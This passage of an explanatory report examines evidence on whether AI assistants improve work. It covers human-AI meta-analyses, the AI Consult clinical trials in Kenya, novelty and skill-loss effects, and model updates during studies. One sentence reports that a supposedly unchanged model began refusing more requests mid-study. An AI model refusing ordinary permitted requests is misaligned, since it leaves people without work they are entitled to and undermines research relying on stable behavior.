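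The "better of the two" is also a slightly unfair standard, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. If people and the AI are equally good, and each score is as uncertain as the average of a group of 50 people, the higher score will exceed the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This could explain some, but not most, of the 0.23 shortfall.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The 420 included papers gave similar results.

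| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI on decision tasks, where the AI alone did much better than they did. Results also tended to be better when people and the AI handled different parts of a job, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

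The gain of 0.53 is probably too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI alone. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. A buyer therefore can't use either average to predict how much one assistant will help with one job.

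### Where the tasks come from

Researchers can write a fixed set of tasks, draw a random sample from real work, or ask participants to bring their own.

| Source of tasks | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Everyone does the same work, and graders can know the right answers | The tasks may suit the assistant unusually well or badly |
| Random sample of real work | The mix of tasks matches the job | Difficulty varies a lot, and the right answer may be unknown |
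| Participants' own tasks | People know the background and care about the result | People may hold back the tasks where AI matters most |

Researchers can use a fixed set of tasks to find out whether an assistant can help with something specific. To estimate how much it helps with a whole job, they have to know how much time people spend on each kind of work. Suppose an office measures the following.

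| Work | Share of the week | Time saved with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 10% | 40% |
| Answering email | 30% | 10% |
| Checking figures | 40% | 0% |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 20% | −5% |

The total saving is 4% + 3% + 0% − 1%, or 6% of the week. A seller who tested only drafting could truthfully report a 40% saving, but a buyer who took that to mean two days a week would expect far too much.

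A random sample can miss rare tasks. If one task in 200 is an emergency, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 78% chance of containing no emergencies. Researchers can include extra emergencies and then give each one less weight in the average. They should also report the emergencies separately, because a small improvement on routine work may not make up for a disaster.

Wherever the tasks come from, researchers should choose them before seeing how the assistant does on them. Otherwise, a company could try 30 tasks, publish only the best five, and get an impressive result from almost any assistant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had a good reason to break this rule, because they wanted to compare tasks that suited GPT-4 with one that didn't, and they explained what they had done.

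### A ladder of outcomes

The results that researchers count can be roughly ranked by how close they are to what people care about. From furthest to closest, they are satisfaction, self-reported gain, speed, quality as rated by experts, and the final result, such as a patient's recovery. The closer results usually cost more to measure. The effects on them also tend to be smaller, because many things besides the assistant influence them.

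People can like a tool that doesn't help them, and they can misjudge whether it helps, as the developers in METR's study did. Speed is a benefit only if the work is just as good, and some consultants using GPT-4 finished sooner but got the wrong answer. Expert ratings are better evidence, but they cover only what the experts see.

A lower rung used as evidence about the top one is a surrogate outcome. For a surrogate to be good, the final result must improve when the assistant improves the surrogate. It isn't enough for the two to be correlated in ordinary circumstances. Without AI, coherent recommendations may well be correct more often, because careful consultants tend to write clearly and get the answer right. GPT-4 improved the writing without improving the answer, so this connection no longer held.

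### Expected savings on simple tasks

*AI and jobs* concludes that experiments on simple tasks have found large productivity gains. But "simple" covers a wide range of tasks, and AI may not raise productivity on the simplest ones.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in the United States. The studies used 12 types of task, each in an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five. Every task took less than five minutes without help.

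In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them without help. Some also predicted the time with AI, and the rest with a human helper. Another 1,001 people did the tasks. They were randomly assigned either to work alone or to a group that had to use a chatbot running GPT-4o.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
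| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People were good at predicting how long they would take alone, but using AI took twice as long as they expected. The time saved by using AI was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.07). On the easy versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower.

Using a chatbot takes time even when its answer is perfect. Participants spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the response. AI therefore can't save time on a task like adding 27 and 56, which people can do faster than they can write the prompt.

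People also underestimated how often they would use AI. One group predicted they would use it on 33% of tasks, while people who had the choice used it on 47%. Experience didn't make people more realistic either. In the third study, participants who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

These results cover only time and leave out a possible benefit in accuracy. Before comparing times, Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers, which were about twice as common among people working alone (4.7%) as among people with AI (2.3%). The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and an assistant that needed less prompting would do better. Still, an employer who asks staff how much time AI would save them should expect the answers to be too high, at least for small jobs.

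### AI Consult: fewer errors in the notes

Researchers have measured the effects of AI Consult on every rung of the ladder. It assists clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training but are not doctors. As a clinician types notes into a patient's electronic record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. AI Consult then shows a green check mark for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red alert for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can still ignore the advice.

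*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of visits.

During the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In absolute terms, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

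OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) introduced these results as coming from a "study of 40,000 patient visits". The doctors rated only 5,666 visits, or about one in seven. That is still a large sample, but the 40,000 figure makes the error estimates seem more precise than they are.

The ratings have two weaknesses that may bias the result in opposite directions. One is that two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the disagreement is random, the measured benefit of the assistant is smaller than its true benefit.

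But the doctors saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better notes. Suppose two clinicians both check a child's ears, but only the one with AI Consult gets a reminder to record it. Her notes will look more thorough even though both children received the same care. This could make the benefit look larger than it is.

Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's models rate the visits. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the doctors found 12.7% fewer. The model might be better at detecting errors, or it might be biased toward notes that another OpenAI model had helped improve. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to give more weight to the doctors' ratings.

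The results for patients were much less clear. When Penda's staff phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### AI Consult: the trial with patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure effects on patients. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. It was cluster-randomized, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians and each patient went into their clinician's group. Patients didn't know which group they were in, and neither did the staff who phoned them after 3 and 14 days.

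The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Together, the two studies give results for every level of the ladder.

| Outcome | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Patients' median score was 4 out of 5 with and without AI Consult | 2026 |
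| Self-reported gain | All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care | 2025 |
| Speed | The median consultation took 11 minutes with and without it | 2026 |
| Rated quality | Clinicians with it made 13% fewer treatment errors | 2025 |
| Rated quality | The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with it | 2026 |
| Final result | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it | 2026 |

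The survey alone would suggest that AI Consult was a great success, although 21 of the 57 clinicians who had it didn't respond. Expert ratings also show a clear benefit, with better ratings in the trial for diagnoses, notes and treatment plans, but the results for patients show no detectable benefit.

One possible reason for the gap is that many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves. The University of Birmingham, the trial's academic partner, makes this point in its statement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 figures fit this explanation. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of the trial's patients, so most of the errors can't have caused a failure within two weeks.

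Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and rejected it completely in 23%.

Notes may also have improved more than care did. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference on several measures that were more concrete, such as whether patients with a fever got antibiotics correctly or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved so few patients that they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

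### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654), a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds ratio was 0.77, which favors AI Consult.

This can happen when one group has more of its patients in places where treatment often fails. Suppose there are only two clinics.

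| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most of the patients in the AI group are at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids the problem.

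The real trial was similarly lopsided. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomizing 103 clinicians doesn't guarantee an even split of patients at each clinic, particularly when some clinicians are much busier than others.

A single clinician with many patients and an unusually high failure rate can also distort the raw figures by noticeably raising the group's total. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinicians, so each very busy clinician has less influence.

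The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult, which fits the explanation that uneven clinics caused the reversal. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the researchers' main analysis. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08 (p = 0.13), so it doesn't establish a benefit. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That is only about 1% of patients, but treatment failed for only about 2%, so the missing results could affect the estimate.

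### Whether the trial was large enough

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, with 80% power. The formula for proportions gives about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number to about 3,500 per group. If 10% of patients drop out, the trial needs about 7,700 in total, so the target of 9,000 was more than enough to detect the planned effect.

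The problem was that a halving was a lot to hope for. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5%, and detecting that takes a far larger trial:

*n* per group = 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That is before allowing for clustering. With about 4,650 patients per group and a design effect of 1.5, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting such a fall.

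Even 1.5% may be optimistic. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and 13% fewer errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, before clustering | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 | 69,000 |

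The researchers couldn't have based their plan on the 13% figure, because the trial began only four days after the 2025 study ended. They considered extending the trial to look for effects on hospitalization and death. Two outside academics calculated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against the extension.

Trials that size are sometimes possible, but few clinics could run one for every new assistant. A trial can be smaller if it studies patients who are more likely to have a bad outcome. If the failure rate were 20% instead of 2%, detecting a fall of one quarter would take about 900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. The result would then apply to those higher-risk patients, not to everyone who visits a clinic.

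### What the two AI Consult studies support together

Both studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. In both, doctors who didn't know which clinicians had used it rated the work of the AI Consult group higher. This is good evidence that AI Consult improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded at Penda.

The two studies aren't fully independent, however. They used nearly the same tool in the same network of clinics, and some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate its benefit. Penda also has an unusually strong quality-improvement program. Clinics without one might have more errors for an assistant to catch, or be less able to get clinicians to use it well.

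The trial probably rules out a halving of treatment failure, since an odds ratio of 0.5 is just outside the confidence interval. The interval still runs from about 9 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about 2 more. Agweyu and colleagues say any benefit is "probably modest". That may well be true, but preventing 9 of 20 failures would not be a modest benefit.

The researchers also describe AI Consult as safe. Reviewers didn't attribute any serious harm to it, and 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were hospitalized or died. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

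Penda can therefore claim that AI Consult improves its clinicians' recorded decisions, but not that it makes patients recover more often. It might still reasonably keep using the tool. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and in an analysis the researchers added later, antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult. A clinic that wanted to replace supervision by senior doctors with AI Consult would need much stronger evidence about patient outcomes, because neither study tested that replacement.

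## Effects over time: novelty, learning and dependence

The AI Consult trial ran for about three months, but many of the other experiments described so far lasted an afternoon or less. An employer who buys an assistant will probably keep it for years, and its effect may change a lot in that time.

### Four processes that change the effect

Novelty is the best-known reason a one-hour study can give a different result from a six-month one. People use a new tool more, or try harder with it, because it is new. This effect is largest on the first day and usually fades within days or weeks.

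Learning to use the tool has the opposite effect. People may be clumsy with a new assistant and even lose time at first, but then they improve quickly and level off.

People who let an assistant do a task may also get worse at doing it themselves, or never become good at it. This usually happens slowly, and it is hard to notice until the assistant is unavailable, because the assistant makes up for what the person can't do.

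The product can change too. An update causes a jump or drop on a particular date for both new and long-time users.

As enthusiasm fades and users gain practice, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose an assistant always saves 5 minutes per report, with some extra saving from enthusiasm at first and from practice later.

| Month | Basic saving | Added by novelty | Added by learning | Total saving |
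|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 6 min | 0 min | 11 min |
| 2 | 5 min | 3 min | 3 min | 11 min |
| 3 | 5 min | 1 min | 5 min | 11 min |
| 6 | 5 min | 0 min | 6 min | 11 min |

Researchers who tracked only the total would see a steady saving of 11 minutes and might conclude that nobody was learning. The firm might then cancel the training that produces more than half of the saving by month six. It would also be disappointed by new employees who had used chatbots for years. They would feel no novelty, and if they still had to learn this particular assistant, they would save only 5 minutes in their first month.

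### How novelty wears off

Companies that run websites have long studied novelty, because they test thousands of small changes on their users. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, which replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a great success, but the increase shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers believe that users were confused and kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another test, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views rose sharply as they kept reloading it.

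Heavy use of an assistant in its first week is poor evidence that it helps, because people may be exploring it or repeating questions it answered badly.

The best evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendly, and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

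The gap between ratings of the warm and cold versions shrank by about 7 points over 19 sessions. Boredom with the warm versions explains only about half of this, because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. A study that tested only warm chatbots would have missed the rise in ratings of the cold ones.

People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this did not change significantly over the month. Novelty seems to have affected how much people enjoyed the chatbot more than how useful they thought it was. But usefulness ratings can fade too. Helpfulness ratings for conversations about personal and emotional topics fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for conversations about politics.

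Kirk and colleagues also found that people can become attached to a chatbot without getting more out of it. Over the month, participants became sadder about conversations ending, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health. Reluctance to give up an assistant, which METR also saw among the developers it studied, is therefore weak evidence of benefit.

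Other people give up chatbots easily. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who played word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Only 6 were still using the chatbot, while 26 were still playing the games.

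Ratings of usefulness sometimes rise with experience. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot slightly more useful with each session and became more willing to take its advice. At the first session, people were less willing to take advice from a chatbot personalized using a survey than from an ordinary one, but this difference faded over later sessions. Researchers who ran only one session would have concluded that this personalization makes people less willing to take a chatbot's advice.

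Changes in how people use an assistant can be just as hard to interpret. In *PAIR* (2026), people used a chatbot for emotional support for two weeks. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 to 5.14, and people wrote shorter messages. Some had learned to get to the point, but one shared less because the advice was repetitive. Another participant couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at talking to it.

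Surveys of office workers conflict for similar reasons. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 124 employees of a US state transportation department rated Copilot less useful after trying it than before. But 81% had little or no experience with Copilot beforehand, so most early ratings measured expectations, and the fall may reflect disappointment more than fading novelty. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), ratings of Copilot rose markedly among scientific staff and only a little among administrators, who had started out more positive. The paper attributes this to learning, which is plausible, but people who start near the top of a rating scale also have less room to rise.

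The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant relationship between how long students used generative AI and how much it affected their results. This is weak evidence against a large novelty effect, because short and long studies also differ in their students, courses and tests, and because the effects of novelty and learning may have canceled out, as in the table above.

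### Detecting a change in the effect

If novelty is wearing off, the difference between the treatment and control groups should shrink steadily over the study. Plotting the difference for each day can show this, but the plot is often too noisy to read. In the msn.com test, the effect on total clicks was significant on the first day, not significant for the next few days, and significant again on the last. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that starting a test on a weekend can also produce a trend that looks like novelty.

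Part of the noise comes from people starting on different dates, so analysts often plot the effect by days since first exposure or by the number of days each person has used the tool. Plotting by days of use can mislead because the heaviest users are unusual. Suppose an assistant always saves 8 minutes a day for 100 keen users and 2 minutes a day for 300 casual ones. The average saving on the first day of use is 3.5 minutes. If only the keen users reach a tenth day, the average for that day is 8 minutes, so people appear to have learned fast even though no one's saving has changed.

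Comparing new users with existing ones, as Microsoft's Copilot survey does, has the same weakness, because existing users are the people who kept using the assistant.

A delayed-start group lets researchers separate the effect of longer use from other changes over time. They randomly divide people into three groups. One gets the assistant in January, another in March, and the third never gets it. In March, the researchers compare the January and March groups. Both have the assistant and work in the same month, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the January group's two extra months of use.

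Sadeghi and colleagues say this design needs many users and a more complicated setup. They propose a simpler method, difference-in-differences, which measures how much the gap between an ordinary treatment group and control group changes over time. If the assistant saves 10 minutes in the first week and 12 in the twelfth, the estimated change from experience is 2 minutes. This method needs no extra groups and has more statistical power, but its estimate can include changes that aren't due to learning. For example, an assistant for accountants might save more time in April because people file more tax returns then.

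### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi turn these ideas into exact estimands for trials of repeated assistant use. Their definitions compare people with different histories at the same moment. Suppose that in week 12, people with four different histories would take the following times to write a report.

| Weeks 1–11 | Week 12 | Time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | Without it | 60 min |
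| Without the assistant | With it | 52 min |
| With the assistant | With it | 48 min |
| With the assistant | Without it | 64 min |

The *global effect* compares always having the assistant with never having it, a saving of 60 − 48 = 12 minutes. The *immediate effect* is what the assistant does for someone using it for the first time that week, a saving of 60 − 52 = 8 minutes. The *habituation effect* is what the earlier weeks of use add, which is 52 − 48 = 4 minutes. These are related by a simple formula:

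global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *skilling effect* is the time taken by people who never had the assistant minus the time taken by people who have just lost it. Here it is 60 − 64 = −4 minutes, so people have become worse at working alone. A positive skilling effect would mean that using the assistant had taught them something.

The global effect alone doesn't show how an assistant's effect changes over time. If an assistant does harm at first but helps after practice, the employer should let people train on it before they use it for real work. If it helps at first and then helps less, people may have begun to trust it too much or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, because it can't be determined from the numbers.

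The definitions also show how difference-in-differences can go wrong. If the immediate effect was a saving of 10 minutes in week 1 and 8 minutes in week 12, the global effect has changed by:

(8 − 10) + 4 = 2 minutes

The simple method would report that experience adds only 2 minutes, when it really adds 4. The other change might come from staff getting faster at writing reports even without the assistant.

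Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some groups always have the assistant, some never do, some get it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten groups, so each is small, and the estimate of the global effect is less precise than in an ordinary trial of the same size. The design makes most sense when researchers can recruit many people and expect their behavior to change.

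Randomizing each task, as METR did with its developers, causes a different problem. People do the control tasks without the assistant but use it on other tasks. If that use had made them as dependent as in the table above, the trial would compare 48 minutes with 64 and show a saving of 16 minutes instead of 12. The real error would probably be smaller, because people in such a trial use the assistant only part of the time. Skill loss would have made AI look better, so it can't explain why METR's developers were slower with AI in early 2025.

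Few researchers have tried to separate these effects, and most of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review did not deal with changing behavior.

### Taking the assistant away

To measure a skilling effect, researchers have to test people after removing the assistant. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in Turkey in fall 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI.

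During practice, students' grades were 48% higher than the control group's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. This harm largely disappeared with GPT Tutor. Practice grades would have been a misleading surrogate outcome here, because they made GPT Base look very good for learning. Asking the students wouldn't have helped much either, since those with AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

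Even a few minutes with AI may affect how people work without it afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people solved problems with or without GPT-5 and were then given three more to solve alone. The first two experiments used fractions and the third reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

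| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The analysis left out about 26% of the control group, compared with 3% of the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

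The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone used AI. The researchers randomly assigned 349 people to use AI and 318 to work without it, and removed the AI after 11 problems. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The evidence of worse performance is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that people give up more easily is weaker than the paper's title suggests and rests mainly on the small reading experiment.

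How people used the AI seems to matter, though the evidence is weak. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Having an AI they didn't use can hardly have improved their scores, so these people were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

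"Skill loss" may also be the wrong name for these results. The control group practiced on 11 problems while many people in the AI group copied answers, so the AI group may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Liu and colleagues also removed the AI without warning. They tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

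The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper reports the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

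Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. The four people who simply had the AI write the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 22 minutes and 65%. Because these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, the contrast is best treated as an idea to test in a future trial.

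The study also shows why readers should be cautious about small pilots. A pilot with 20 people found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin sensibly planned the main study for an effect half that size, and found one slightly smaller still. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

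In all these experiments, people learned or practiced something over a short period. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is harder to get. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced doctors, after months of working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it than they had before. That study was observational, so something else that changed during those months might explain the drop.

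### Designs meant to prevent the loss

GPT Tutor protected learning by restricting what the AI would do. Maier and colleagues tested whether people could keep full access to the AI and still learn. In August 2026, they had people practice fractions and then take a test alone. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for an answer. The final analysis included 704 participants.

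One of the five groups had no AI, and another had the plain assistant. A third had the assistant and also got feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed to it and what that meant for their practice. A fourth earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. The fifth got both the feedback and the points.

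The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a problem alone on the test (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The points system had no significant effect on either outcome. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030 for the feedback. Ordinary two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06, so the benefit needs to be confirmed in another trial.

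It is also unclear whether there was any loss to prevent. People with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test problems and those without AI solved 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having to ask for the answer may have been enough to protect people, since fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant ever did. But the comparison had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, so the two results are compatible.

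An employer can reasonably conclude that an assistant that gives finished answers is risky for trainees. Whether this matters depends on the skill. Few offices would mind if their staff got worse at long division, but a hospital needs doctors who can notice when the AI is wrong.

### Six months of ordinary work

The Copilot experiment at 66 firms is one of the few randomized workplace trials long enough for much of the novelty to fade. Its estimate of time saved on email covers only the second half of the six-month trial, so it is better evidence of a lasting benefit than a result from the first few weeks. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that people offered access, including those who didn't use it, saved an average of 1.4 hours a week, or 12% of their email time.

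Some effects may take longer than six months to appear. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* concludes that Copilot mainly changed what people could change on their own, not what required coordination. A worker can start answering email faster right away, but replacing a weekly meeting with an AI summary requires everyone else to agree. A trial that gives Copilot to only half the workers may also make such agreements less likely, so it could underestimate the effect of firm-wide adoption.

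The experiment measured how people worked with Copilot, but not how well they could work after losing it. A firm worried about skill loss could end a similar trial by asking everyone to do one representative task without AI. This would estimate the effect on skill after six months instead of 15 minutes, at least among people willing to do the task.

### When the model changes during a study

Six months is also long enough for the assistant to change. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study. Companies can change the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use, often without announcing it.

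If an update reaches everyone with the assistant at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of having access to the service over the trial period, not the effect of a single version. Suppose the assistant saves 6 minutes per report before an update and 10 minutes after it. A trial with the update halfway through would find an average saving of 8 minutes, which matches neither version. That average may be more relevant to a firm buying a subscription than the effect of one frozen version, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular model is safe.

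The comparison becomes biased when an update reaches one group before another. If a trial tests whether training helps people use a chatbot, and the trained group happens to get a better model a month early, the measured effect of the training would include some of the new model's benefit. Versions can also differ within the group that has the assistant. If the keenest users get the update first, researchers can't tell whether the new version or the users' own enthusiasm made them faster.

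A model update can also be mistaken for learning. If everyone starts in January and the model improves in March, people will suddenly do better in their third month of use. A delayed-start group helps because both groups use the same version on any day in April. Researchers should compare the groups on the same date, rather than one group's first week in January with the other's first week in March.

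The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want AI companies to guarantee that a model version will stay fixed for the length of a study, and to label every version clearly. Researchers can instead use a model whose weights anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. They then control the model, though they still have to keep its instructions and tools the same. Wang and Baiocchi define their estimands on the assumption that the assistant stays fixed throughout the trial.

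Testing a fixed version of the assistant keeps the treatment the same for everyone and lets other researchers repeat the study, but the result can still go out of date. By the time a six-month trial ends, most people may be using a newer model, and only measurements after release can show whether the benefit has lasted. When researchers can't freeze the model, they should at least record the version and date of every session so they can check whether the effect changed when the assistant changed.

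## Preregistration, choices in analysis and independent checking

Many decisions can change a study's result, including which version of a model to test. Researchers often make some of these decisions after seeing part of the data, and are then more likely to report a chance difference as a benefit.

### Ten outcomes and no effect

Suppose an assistant makes no difference at all, and researchers compare two groups on ten unrelated outcomes. At the usual alpha of 5%, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance of at least one false effect is:

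1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40%

Half of these flukes would make the assistant look harmful, so the chance of at least one apparent *benefit* is 1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or about 22%. It returns to 40% if the researchers use one-sided tests at 5%. Real outcomes usually overlap, which lowers the risk. For example, people who write longer reports also tend to cite more sources.

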